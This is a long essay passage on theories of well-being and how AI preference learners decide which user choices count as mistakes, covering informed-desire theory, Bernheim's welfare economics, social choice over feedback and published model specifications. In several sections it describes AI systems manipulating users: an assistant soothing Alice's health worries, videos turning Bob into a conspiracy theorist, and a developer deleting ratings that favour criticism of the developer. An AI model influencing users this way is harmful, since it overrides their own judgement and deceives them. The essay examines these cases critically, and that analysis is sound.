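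Eden Lin argued in 2019 that theorists who base a person's good on their attitudes need not idealize those attitudes. Lin proposes assessing what happens in each possible life by the attitudes the person would have in that life. Once married, the woman would not want the marriage, so it would not be good for her. Sobel mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. On Lin's view, pineapple can be good for this person because they would like it when they ate it, and this explanation doesn't require a better-informed self.

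A company that took this view would ask users to judge an answer after they had acted on it, and would have little reason to reweight their first impressions. This is an attractive way to collect labels, but the answer may have changed the person judging it. After an AI system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he was delighted by every further conspiracy theory it showed him. An informed-desire theorist can object that Bob's delight rests on false beliefs. Someone whose theory counts people's attitudes without correcting them needs a different objection, or must accept that the system did Bob good.

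*On the limits of idealized values* gives a related reason to idealize, which is to allow that people can be wrong about what to value. It seems possible to reach middle age and conclude that one has cared about the wrong things. But the theorist then faces Enoch's question again, and has to say what makes the later judgement correct and the earlier one wrong. If the answer is only that the person had more information when making the later judgement, the theorist is back to Sobel's reason.

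### Fumagalli's payoffs

Fumagalli gives a more practical reason. He says satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. He uses this claim to argue that accurate information and transitivity are reliable criteria for finding the preferences that matter to welfare. Whether this claim supports the informed-desire theory depends on how one measures the payoffs.

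Part of his evidence is that people with intransitive preferences are vulnerable to a sure loss. Thoma's flat-hunter preferred flat D to C, E to D, and C to E. Suppose they own flat C and will pay £100 for each swap to a flat they prefer. They pay to move to D, then to E, then back to C, and are left with the same flat and £300 less. They can recognise this as a loss because they want the money, so the argument doesn't rely on a standard outside their own desires. But an actual-desire theorist can use it too, and it doesn't show which of the three preferences the person should give up.

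Fumagalli also cites cases in which acting on ill-informed preferences stops people from reaching their own welfare-related goals. Ron's request is such a case, since he wants to recover. If people already have these goals, information is useful as a means of reaching them, and the cases again support the actual-desire theory at least as well as the informed-desire theory.

To support the informed-desire theory in particular, the claim would have to cover people whose goals would change with information, such as someone who now prefers films but would come to love opera. If a payoff is the satisfaction of informed desires, opera has the higher payoff for this person, but only by definition. Measuring payoffs by pleasure or health would make the claim factual and testable, but it would also mean judging desires by a standard other than desire.

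Fumagalli could reply by using his distinction between fundamental and intermediate constituents of welfare. Intermediate constituents are good for people in themselves, but count as part of welfare only because of their relation to something fundamental. Health and friendship could be intermediate constituents, good for people because informed people want them. Fumagalli could then treat them as payoffs without becoming an objective-list theorist. This reply is consistent, but it makes the value of the payoffs depend on informed preferences, so the payoffs cannot be an independent reason to give those preferences priority.

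His claim works better as a reason to use informed preferences in practice. Someone unsure which theory of well-being is true might correct Ron's request because accurate information tends to help people according to most such theories. That person accepts the evidential claim and adds that informed choices are better evidence than uninformed ones.

### Reading a company's reasons

Suppose four companies give less weight to videos people choose late at night, and each publishes a different reason. All four could use the same data and program. But the reasons differ in what evidence should lead a company to drop the correction, and in what they imply about well-being.

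| Stated reason | Evidence against the correction | Theory the reason supports |
|---|---|---|
| Late choices get in the way of what users already want | Users want the videos for their own sake, more than anything the videos cost them | Actual-desire theory |
| Users would want something else if they knew what each option was like | Users who know this still want the videos | Informed-desire theory |
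| Users who watch less at night are happier, or healthier | Their mood, or their health, does not improve | Hedonism, or an objective-list theory |
| Late choices are a poor guide to what users will click on tomorrow | Predictions do not improve | None |

The second company is committed to the informed-desire theory only if it claims to do what is best for users and has no deeper reason for trusting their informed wants. If it trusts those wants because informed people tend to choose what makes them happy, its standard is happiness. To work out its own view, a company can ask what it would do for the viewer who knowingly stays up for a favourite comedian's farewell show.

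## Whether a list of mistakes can be neutral between theories

Researchers who build preference learners seldom publish reasons of this kind. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart and colleagues, reviews 94 papers that treat human values as a central topic, selected from 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four highly cited alignment papers. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The review found that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% rely on maximising a utility function, openly or implicitly.

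Some of this is unsurprising, because three of the four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback. The first figure is also rough, because the two readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, and they would have agreed about 67% of the time if each had answered "no" at random 79% of the time. They agreed about 85% of the time on the questions about preferences and utility. A paper that leaves values undefined may not need a theory of well-being, for instance if it only aims to make summaries more accurate.

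Some researchers present their silence about theories of well-being as an advantage. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, who claim that their method is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as it receives enough feedback. But a learner that gives less weight to late-night choices ranks the viewer's options whether or not its designers name a theory. To be agnostic about well-being, the designers would need a neutral rule for identifying mistakes, one that favours no theory of well-being over another. They might count only factual errors, rank options only where people choose consistently between them, or count only choices that are mistakes under every theory.

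### Counting only factual errors

In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best and pears least. She looked inside both boxes earlier, but she misremembers and picks the yellow one because she thinks it contains bananas. Under Bernheim's 2016 test, her choice is a mistake because her belief about the boxes conflicts with information available to her, and she would have picked the red box without that error. If she liked pears more than apples, she would still have misremembered, but her choice would not be a mistake under the test.

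This definition avoids a common circularity. Economists often define mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim instead looks for evidence of what the person believed. If Norma opens the box and says she forgot about the pears, she has identified an error, but if she says only that she would have been happier with apples, she may just have changed her mind.

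The definition also works for harder choices. Bernheim compares an investment of $10 that earns 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, with one that pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24. Someone who forgets that interest earns interest would expect only $19 from the first. If a person offers less for the first investment and also fails a test on compound interest, Bernheim would disregard that offer and use their offer for the second to measure what the money is worth to them.

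Bernheim, Ambuehl and Lusardi used pairs of this kind to evaluate a lesson on compound interest. The lesson improved people's knowledge and moved their offers in the expected direction, but their decisions were no better overall. People had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson, so they changed their offers indiscriminately. A preference learner could fail in the same way if it corrected everyone for an average bias.

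The definition sets a high standard of proof. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people buy less when the posted price includes tax than when shops add it at the till. They assumed that the mistakes occur when the posted price leaves out the tax. Bernheim replies that they did not demonstrate an error, since their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the taxes. Seeing the full price might just make people think more about what else they could buy.

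By the same standard, the late-night viewer makes no mistake if they know how tired they will be and watch anyway. Bernheim doubts that economists should always side with a person's long-term plans, and wonders whether those who do are successful workaholics who think everyone should be like them. He makes an exception for addiction. He and Antonio Rangel cite evidence that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so choices made near those cues rest on a faulty forecast.

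A hedonist can agree that Norma made a mistake but cannot accept that *only* factual errors are mistakes, because then no informed choice could be a mistake. Bernheim defends limiting mistakes to factual errors by distinguishing direct judgements, which are about ends, from indirect judgements, which are about means. In his view, economic research has found fault only with indirect judgements, and an analyst who disputes a direct judgement merely has a different opinion about what makes a life good.

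He also says that relying on choices lets economists "finesse" the question of what well-being is, because they judge each person's welfare by that person's own conception of it. This makes the rule neutral between Norma's idea of a good life and her neighbour's, but not between theories of well-being, because hedonists and objective-list theorists think people can be wrong about what is good for them. Fumagalli suggests that one may regard Bernheim's approach as a version of the informed-desire theory.

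Hedonists would still dispute some cases if a designer dropped the word "only", counted factual errors as mistakes, and left other choices open. Suppose a student takes a music degree in the false belief that it leads to well-paid jobs. If they had known the facts, they would have chosen accounting, which they would have enjoyed far less, even allowing for the higher pay. By Bernheim's definition, the student made a mistake. A hedonist would say that the false belief did the student good. Everyone can agree that the belief was false, but judging whether acting on it was bad for the student requires a theory of well-being.

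### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to assess welfare without asking what people really want. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, features of a situation that may affect a choice but that the person assessing welfare does not treat as relevant. Examples include the time of the choice, the wording of the options, and which option is the default.

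One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In symbols, x ranks above y if

y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

Here X is a set of options, d is an ancillary condition, C(X, d) is what the person would choose, and G is the set of situations in which choices count as a guide to welfare. If the person sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, neither ranks higher.

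The ranking cannot contain a cycle as long as G includes a choice from every finite set of options. If it contained one, a person offered all the options in the cycle at once could not choose any of them, because they never choose an option when the one ranked above it is available.

In Thoma's example, a flat-hunter comparing two flats at a time chooses D over C, E over D, and C over E. Suppose they then choose D from all three. They have now chosen D with E available, so E no longer ranks above D. D still ranks above C, and C above E, so D is the only flat that no other flat ranks above.

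The rule has more trouble with the late-night videos. Suppose the viewer always chooses to sleep at eleven when deciding that morning, but always chooses to watch when deciding at eleven. The time of the choice is an ancillary condition.

| Choices that count | Result |
|---|---|
| Morning and eleven o'clock | Neither option ranks higher |
| Morning only | Sleeping ranks above watching |
| Eleven o'clock only | Watching ranks above sleeping |

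To get a ranking, someone must discard one set of choices. Bernheim and Rangel describe arguments for discarding either. The earlier choice may be the better guide because distance from a temptation prevents lapses of self-control, but the later one may be better because people fully appreciate a reward only at the moment of choice. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone cannot identify the planner. So anyone who discards the evening choices has already decided that sleeping is better.

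Asking the viewer to decide which of the two choices should count could not settle impartially whether distance from temptation improves their judgement. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this decision would have to come before eleven o'clock to make a difference. The viewer would therefore make it at a distance from the temptation, just as they make the morning choice.

Some reasons for discarding choices are less controversial. In another of their examples, a person chooses one option after hearing a description of both, but the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read the text, it makes sense to disregard the second choice. This again applies Bernheim's test for factual errors, which helps with the videos only if the viewer has misunderstood something.

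Other reasons sound technical but still favour one side. Bernheim and Rangel consider people who give extra weight to the present, and ask what happens if we keep only choices that settle a whole plan at once rather than step by step. They prove that, for ordinary decisions about when to spend a sum of money, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the first moment. Later choices cannot overrule it, because nobody can choose what they have already consumed. Under a similar restriction, the viewer's best plan for a month of evenings would be the one they preferred on the first morning.

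A preference learner would also need to decide which choices are noise. The viewer went to bed on time on eight of the thirty nights, so even their choices at eleven o'clock conflict. Under the Boltzmann rule, every option has some chance of being chosen. Someone who picks the better of two options 88% of the time has about a 2% chance of doing so thirty times in a row. A rule that counted every slip would rank almost nothing, and deciding which slips to ignore requires a rationality assumption.

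The rule is not neutral even when choices agree. If the viewer decides in the morning to stay up for their favourite comedian's farewell show, and still wants to at eleven, the rule ranks watching above sleeping. A hedonist would disagree if the next day's tiredness outweighed the fun. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices are a guide to welfare "because they are choices", and they do not let an analyst overrule consistent choices with a separate measure of happiness.

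### Counting only what every theory condemns

A designer can also start from the theories of well-being and look for verdicts they share. *Behavioral welfare economics* (2020) aims for what Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", a principle that people can accept while disagreeing about more fundamental questions. Applied to mistakes, this approach suggests correcting a choice only if some alternative would be better for the person according to hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories alike.

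The clearest case is someone with many good years ahead who drinks poison because they think it is medicine. They lose the pleasures of those years, the satisfaction of most of their desires, and their health, friendships and knowledge. The theories also agree about American visitors to London who look left instead of right and step in front of a bus. In the earlier comparison, hedonism, informed desires and an objective list all favoured sleep on the work night. So this rule could count the viewer's choice as a mistake even if they knew all the facts, which Bernheim's definition does not allow.

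But whether impatience counts as a mistake depends on which desire theories the designer includes. If a person's good is whatever they most want when they choose, the late-night viewer does what is best for them by watching. A designer who includes that version of the actual-desire theory has to take late-night videos off the list of mistakes.

Even if theories of well-being agree about how good each outcome is, that does not determine how much risk a person should accept. Suppose a patient can live with a chronic illness, an outcome worth 6 on every theory, or have an operation with an 80% chance of a full recovery, worth 10, and a 20% chance of an outcome worth 0. The operation is worth 8 on average, but the patient refuses it because they prefer the certain 6. To call the refusal a mistake, a designer would have to add a theory of rational choice under risk.

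The theories can also disagree about an achievement that brings no enjoyment. Suppose a mathematician spends ten miserable years on a proof and completes it. A hedonist would call this a mistake if a more pleasant career was available. An objective-list theorist whose list includes achievement might call the years well spent. A desire theorist's verdict would depend on whether the mathematician still cared about the proof by the end.

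Even when a choice is a mistake under every theory, the theories may imply different corrections. On the day off in the earlier comparison, the viewer had resolved to be in bed by eleven. Suppose the viewer could also watch one episode and go to bed at midnight.

| Option | Pleasure | Informed desires | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed at eleven | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Comedy until one | 4 | 2 | 0 |
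| Lectures until one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One episode, bed at midnight | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

On each theory, some option is better than going to bed at midnight, but no option is better on all three. An assistant could not replace the viewer's choice without favoring some theory over another.

The list of mistakes also depends on which theories the designers consult, because each additional theory can only remove items. A view on which suffering is good for people because it builds character would remove many. Excluding that view as implausible may be sensible, but it is not neutral. Objective-list theories also differ from one another in their lists and weights. Hersch's proposal that well-being consists of endorsed veridical experiences would replace the separate theories with a compromise, but a hedonist who accepted it would have to stop counting pleasant illusions toward well-being.

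Designers must also decide what the assistant should do when the theories disagree. If it leaves every disputed choice to the user, it lets the viewer watch the farewell show, which an informed-desire theorist would want and a hedonist would not. Designers may have good reasons to defer to the user, such as respect for autonomy, but the result is still not neutral between the two theories.

### Whether "informed" is a neutral word

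McQuillin and Sugden, in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics* (2012), object to the standards economists use to correct preferences. Fumagalli reports their claim that "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" are "inescapably normative" concepts. The example of the late-night viewer makes this plausible. A complete description of an evening of videos would contain countless facts, including how many times each comedian blinks, so someone has to select the ones that matter. A hedonist would tell the viewer how each option will feel, while an objective-list theorist might emphasise what the viewer could learn. Unlimited cognition has a similar problem, since even perfect reasoning may not determine how much health Joe should give up for a slice of cake.

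McQuillin and Sugden also note that economists have traditionally had three reasons to care about satisfying preferences: happiness, people's own assessment of their well-being, and freedom. If a person's preferences are consistent, an economist may not need to say which reason matters most. But the choice could matter a great deal for the late-night viewer, because an economist concerned with happiness might favour switching off the videos, while one concerned with freedom would favour leaving the decision to the viewer.

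*Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality* (Fumagalli 2025) reports a related objection to consistency conditions from Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman. They argue that these conditions provide "no basis at all" for determining which preferences track a person's welfare, since there is usually more than one way to remove an inconsistency. They add that people may still be discovering what they like, and that the drawbacks of making all of one's preferences consistent can outweigh the benefits.

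Whether someone is inconsistent can depend on how one describes the options. Fumagalli discusses a person who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cake, and cake to an apple. These preferences form a cycle only if "an apple when the alternative is a banana" and "an apple when the alternative is cake" count as the same option. If analysts could always redescribe options this way, nobody would ever violate consistency, and the requirement would be empty. Fumagalli replies that analysts can often tell which redescriptions are justified by asking whether a feature makes, or plausibly could make, a difference to the person's preferences. That test is reasonable, but it relies on judgements about what could plausibly matter to someone, and those are not neutral either.

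Fumagalli accepts that attempts to identify informed preferences typically depend on evaluative assumptions. He attributes this to the concept of welfare, which is partly descriptive and partly evaluative, and denies that this dependence is a special weakness of the informed-desire theory. He also argues that accurate information and consistency can narrow the range of plausible answers, even when more than one remains.

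This is a good defence of using such conditions, though it means giving up the claim to complete neutrality. We can see that Ron should know which medicine is more likely to cure him without defining complete information. Any sensible selection of facts would include that one, and on each of the main theories recovery is better for him than continued illness. The definition matters more for the viewer, whose choice can change depending on which facts are emphasised.

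Designers can test how much of their list of mistakes is neutral between theories. Bernheim recommends repeating an analysis under different views of which choices deserve deference, to see which conclusions depend on those views. Suppose a company has a list of 1,000 corrections its assistant might make. It could check each one using only morning choices, only evening choices, and both together, scoring the results each time by pleasure, informed desires and several objective lists. If 600 corrections pass every check, the company can make them without choosing between the theories it tested. For each of the other 400, it can publish the assumption the correction depends on.

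## Who may decide what counts as a mistake

A company can publish the assumptions behind its disputed corrections, but its users may still ask what gives it the right to make those corrections. A rule for identifying mistakes is legitimate if its designers adopted it in a way that the people subject to it have reason to accept.

A rule for deciding what counts as a mistake can be legitimate without being neutral between theories of well-being. Someone who signs up for a sleep coach has asked for a system that puts health first, so they have reason to accept its rule even though it favours one theory. Neutrality is also not enough to make a rule legitimate. An assistant might make only the corrections that every theory supports, but make them secretly and give users no way to turn them off.

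### Better off, as judged by themselves

Each person is the most obvious authority on their own mistakes. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they want to influence choices in ways that make people better off, "as judged by themselves". An actual person seems able to apply this standard, unlike their earlier one of complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. If the late-night viewer says the next morning that the assistant was right to switch off the videos, the correction meets this standard.

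Sunstein returned to the phrase in a 2018 article. He thinks the standard works when people already know what they want, as when a driver uses satellite navigation to reach an address, and when they want help with self-control, as many smokers do. But it doesn't single out one policy when people would be content with any of several outcomes, or would come to prefer an outcome because someone steered them towards it.

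Carroll and colleagues describe a case of this kind. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Suppose its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, and she ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

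Now suppose that Alice would have ended up healthier and grateful if the assistant had kept refusing. She would end up approving of whichever policy the assistant followed, so her final verdict can't show which was better. Carroll and colleagues compare several rules for choosing which self's verdict counts. The table applies five of them to Alice.

| Whose verdict counts | What the assistant does | Main problem |
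|---|---|---|
| Alice at the start | Refuses fast food, whatever she says later | She can never change her mind |
| Alice at each moment | Soothes her, if enough satisfying meals follow | Changing her can pay off |
| Alice at the end | Soothes her, if that leaves her most satisfied | Her earlier verdicts count for nothing |
| Alice as she would have become without the assistant | Depends on how she would have changed | The assistant can't help her do better than that |
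| Every Alice who could result | Acts only if all of them prefer it to doing nothing | It may never be able to act |

They also point out that a formula that uses only a person's changing rewards can't distinguish good influence from bad. Their conspiracy theorist, Bob, hates the first video and loves the later ones, but a child might feel the same way about piano lessons. Most people would object to the videos' influence on Bob and welcome the lessons' influence on the child.

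### Regret as a sign of what people want

A learner that relies on people's verdicts needs some way to determine which of their words and feelings are reliable. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that the planner cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, has explored having the learner treat expressions of regret as true information about what people want. This is a normative assumption of the kind he and Mindermann think a learner needs.

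In Armstrong's example, someone receives either a sword or a phone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. If expressed regret is truthful, they wanted the sword. But they could still be anti-rational, since perhaps they wanted the sword, also wanted to lie about it, and failed completely at lying. The learner can test this by letting people influence which gift they get. Someone who tries to get the sword and is then happy with it is probably rational, while someone who tries to avoid it and is then happy with it is probably not. Over many such tests, a preference for simple explanations helps the learner identify the planner, but only if it assumes that expressed regret is truthful.

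Armstrong accepts that people do not always mean what they say about regret. They may praise a disappointing present to spare a relative's feelings. A designer could ask people when their regrets are genuine, but would then have to assume that those answers are reliable. Armstrong also warns against building a system that only minimises regret, because it might keep the viewer from finding out what they had missed.

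Armstrong treats the assumption about regret as part of the definition of what a person wants, so we can only judge whether the definition is good. For most commercial systems, the developer makes that judgement.

### Developers and automated judges

Developers can decide for themselves what counts as a mistake or delegate the decision, as Horter and colleagues did when they asked a language model to estimate which labels reflected a bias. Either way, they can be accused of paternalism, which is interfering with people's choices for their own good. The charge is most serious when those people do not share the developer's view of what is good for them.

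One reply is that some influence is unavoidable. Sunstein and Thaler make this point about cafeterias, which have to put the food somewhere. A video service also has to arrange its home page somehow, but the company could choose an arrangement at random, or ask its users, without relying on its own view of what is good for them.

A better reply appeals to consent. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people ask a system to help them act on their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else chooses or imposes those goals. An assistant that switches off the videos because the viewer asked it to is no more paternalistic than a friend who agrees to hide someone's cigarettes.

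This reply depends on what people have agreed to and whether they can change their minds. Accepting a long list of terms when installing an app is a poor basis for overriding someone's choices two years later. Alice did make a specific request, but then she withdrew it. She and her assistant could agree at the outset that any change to its instructions would take effect after 24 hours. She would keep control of her diet, and a passing craving would not be enough to change the rule. The delay favours wishes that last at least a day, so the assistant should explain this when she sets it up.

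Consent is harder to obtain for a reward model, because the labels come from one group and the trained system serves another. Raters may have agreed to let their employer discard careless work, but users have not necessarily agreed to this, even though it affects the answers they receive.

### Votes, weights and deleted labels

A rule that affects many people could instead come from a collective procedure. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) recommend using social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences or judgements. They suggest collecting feedback from a representative sample of the people a system affects, or letting those people elect representatives.

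They also ask whether developers should correct feedback for behavioural effects at all. Doing so seems to require a model in which these effects hide people's "true" values, and they question whether such values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether a correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback.

That abuse would be easy. Suppose 100 raters compare a chatbot answer that criticises the chatbot's developer with one that does not, and 60 prefer the critical answer. The log-odds in its favour are about 0.4. The developer then attributes 30 of those 60 labels to a "negativity bias" and deletes them. The log-odds fall to about −0.3, the chatbot learns to avoid criticising the developer, and nobody could discover the deletion from the finished reward model alone.

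The developer could guard against this by publishing how many labels it removed from each side, in this case 30 of 60 and none of 40, and letting outsiders inspect a sample. An uneven count does not prove abuse, since nearly all the errors can be on one side when a question has a correct answer, as in the Linda problem. But a developer who removes labels unevenly on a question of taste or politics should have to explain why.

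Reducing the weight of some people's labels also conflicts with anonymity, the requirement in social choice theory that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this democratic norm should apply to AI feedback, since some raters may have more experience than others. Giving a doctor's label extra weight makes sense for judging whether an answer about drug doses is accurate, but less sense for judging whether staying up late is worth being tired.

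The choice of voting rule matters too. The rankings below come from Conitzer and colleagues. Suppose the voters are choosing among three policies for an assistant: A corrects only factual errors, B also corrects impatience, and C corrects anything that harms health.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
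| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, so B comes first. Because the three rules choose different policies, the voters have not settled the matter until they have also accepted a voting rule.

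A well-chosen rule for combining ratings can sometimes make correction unnecessary. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10, and a third, who thinks it deserves a 3, gives it 0 to pull the average down from 5 to 4. A learner would have trouble telling this tactic from sincere dislike. If the system uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way, and the third person gains nothing by exaggerating.

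AI companies have experimented with public input. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a demographically representative group of about 1,000 people to draft principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias than before and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of its guidelines where they diverged from public opinion, though it rejected some proposals as too risky. These exercises give people some influence over general principles, but the companies still decide what to adopt.

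Even a fair vote has limited authority over choices that mainly affect one person. If 90% of users think playing games at three in the morning is a mistake, that gives a night-shift nurse little reason to accept a lock on her console. A vote is better suited to something users have to share, such as a chatbot's default tone.

### Leaving people free to choose

Robert Sugden would avoid deciding which choices are mistakes. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should address their recommendations to individuals who want to cooperate for mutual benefit, not to a planner who wants to make them better off. He thinks people have reason to want more opportunity to get whatever they might want, even if those wants are changeable and inconsistent. He therefore uses an opportunity criterion, which means judging arrangements by what people can choose.

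In its simplest form, the criterion implies that one set of options gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set plus something else they might want. At eleven o'clock, a viewer who can choose between sleeping and watching has more opportunity than one whose screen is locked. The assistant would not need to know whether the viewer's afternoon wish or evening wish was the real one. Sugden describes a person who treats their past, present and future choices all as their own, and so does not see a change of mind as a fault to be prevented.

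Many people want to restrict their later choices. A viewer who asks in the afternoon to be locked out at eleven that night gains an option in the afternoon and loses one at eleven. Someone who regarded the evening's choice as equally their own would have no reason to want the lock, but the viewer may not regard it that way. A company could offer the lock and let each user decide, but this would respect the user's choice in the afternoon and not the one at eleven.

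The criterion is also little help with ranking options, which is the main task of a preference learner. Suppose a service has a million videos and shows ten of them on its home page. If users can search for the rest, they have the same million options whichever ten it shows, but the selection strongly affects what they watch. Chatbots have a similar problem because they usually give one answer at a time. Sugden's approach might favour letting users choose between competing ranking systems, only some of which would correct for impatience.

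### When a correction makes itself true

Any procedure that relies on people's approval has the problem that the system may have shaped that approval. Suppose the assistant assumes that late-night videos are a mistake and switches them off every night. After six months, the viewer has lost interest in them and says the assistant was right. If it had played the next video automatically instead, the viewer might have become more attached to them and approved of the autoplay.

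Approval is weak evidence that a correction was good if people tend to approve of whatever they are used to. Suppose 95% of users approve of a correction that is good for them, and 85% approve of one that is bad for them. A user's approval then multiplies the odds that the correction was good by only 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1. A company could learn more by randomly giving half of its willing users a lock and the other half automatic playback. If 85% of each group approved of their own setting, the company would learn very little. If 85% of the lock group approved of theirs and only 40% of the automatic playback group did, it would have some evidence in favour of the lock.

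Carroll and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to change people even if nobody intends it. In their theorem, a person starts with one reward function, and the system can permanently switch them to another. A system that adds up rewards as the person feels them at the time will make the switch if it plans far enough ahead and the switch allows a higher long-run average reward than any policy that leaves the person alone. Planning only for the short term does not remove the problem, because the system may then favour clickbait, which brings immediate reward but later loses the user's trust.

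Researchers can also change people's answers deliberately so that they fit the learner's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this with a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People compared pairs of short paths. One common model assumes that they prefer the path with the higher total reward. Another, called the regret model, assumes that they prefer the path whose moves fall least short of the best ones available. (This is regret in the technical sense, and nobody has to feel it.)

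The two models can make opposite predictions from the same reward function. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal and makes three moves. On path A, it collects one coin and ends four moves from the goal. On path B, it collects nothing and ends two moves away. Path A has the higher total so far, −2 compared with −3, but the best possible play afterwards leads to a final score of 44 from A and 45 from B. With β = 1, the first model predicts that 73% of people will choose A, and the second predicts that 73% will choose B.

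Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to push people towards each model in turn, and compared each group with one they had not tried to influence.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards the total-reward model | Shift towards the regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant score for each path | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
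| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The other versions asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to favour a third model significantly moved people towards the regret model instead. The groups were small, and the tests compared individual labels even though each person gave dozens, so the p-values may overstate how well the results would carry over to other people.

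The reward functions learned from the influenced labels usually led to near-optimal play more often. In one exception, people who learned to add up rewards followed the total-reward model closely, but the learner did worse with their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from such labels. So closer agreement with a rationality assumption does not guarantee a better estimate of what people want.

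Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. That is plausible in their game, because they taught everyone the scoring beforehand and could check the results against it. The same claim would be harder to establish for raters comparing two replies to someone who is thinking of leaving their partner. Asking which reply has better immediate outcomes may favour comfort, while asking which shows better judgement may favour frankness. Neither answer can be checked against a known score, so the developer's choice of question could decide which value the system learns.

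### A limit on false beliefs

If AI systems inevitably influence what people want, developers can at least restrict how they do it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes several restrictions, one of which it calls epistemic integrity. For every belief b that affects a person's preferences, the system must satisfy

E[error(b at time t + 1)] ≤ error(b at time t)

The system must not take actions that are expected to make the belief less accurate. The rule covers factual errors but not moral disagreements, and the paper advises caution where reliable evidence is limited.

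Suppose Alice thinks there is a 40% chance that her diet will make her ill, and the best evidence puts it at 50%. If error is the square of the difference, hers is 0.01. If an assistant soothes her until she thinks the chance is 10%, her error rises to 0.16, so epistemic integrity forbids the soothing. But if the assistant showed her pictures of burgers every evening until she cared less about her health, her estimate of the risk might stay at 40%, and the rule would then permit it.

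The paper has other constraints for such cases. One requires that the person, judging by their preferences at the end, would not reject how things went. This would not protect Alice, because she is satisfied once she has been soothed. Another limits how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a baseline policy. This might protect her, depending on the baseline, which the designers have to choose. The paper acknowledges that such choices are normative.

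Epistemic integrity resembles the information condition of the informed-desire theory, but it does not imply that theory, because it restricts how a system may influence people and does not specify what is good for them. It is not neutral between theories of well-being, since a hedonist might approve of a comforting falsehood that never did any harm. It could still be legitimate, because people with very different ideas of a good life have reason not to want their assistant to mislead them.

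### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to treat users, calls the assistant a tool for empowering users and developers. The October 2025 version aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and lets users and developers override some default behaviour. This wording emphasises people's control over the system and does not commit OpenAI to a theory of well-being. It is closer to Sugden's concern with opportunity than to a standard for correcting preferences.

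Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude, the company's AI model, to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It says that whether a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether the user would endorse it on reflection. But it also treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

The phrase "on reflection" suggests an informed-desire theory, though it could equally express respect for people's considered choices. "Flourishing" is more common among objective-list theorists, and the document's examples fit that reading, since it treats flattery and isolation as harmful and supports honesty, human connection and personal growth. The two standards could conflict over someone who, after careful thought, is content to have Claude as their only confidant. An informed-desire theorist might see no mistake, while an objective-list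 theorist who values friendship would. A document that uses both standards leaves the model to weigh them in such cases.

Anthropic describes the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that the model's behaviour might not always match it. It credits many people inside and outside the company, and several Claude models, as contributors. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Publishing these documents helps with that, but a user who disagrees with a correction also needs a way to turn it off or a realistic chance of getting the company to change it.
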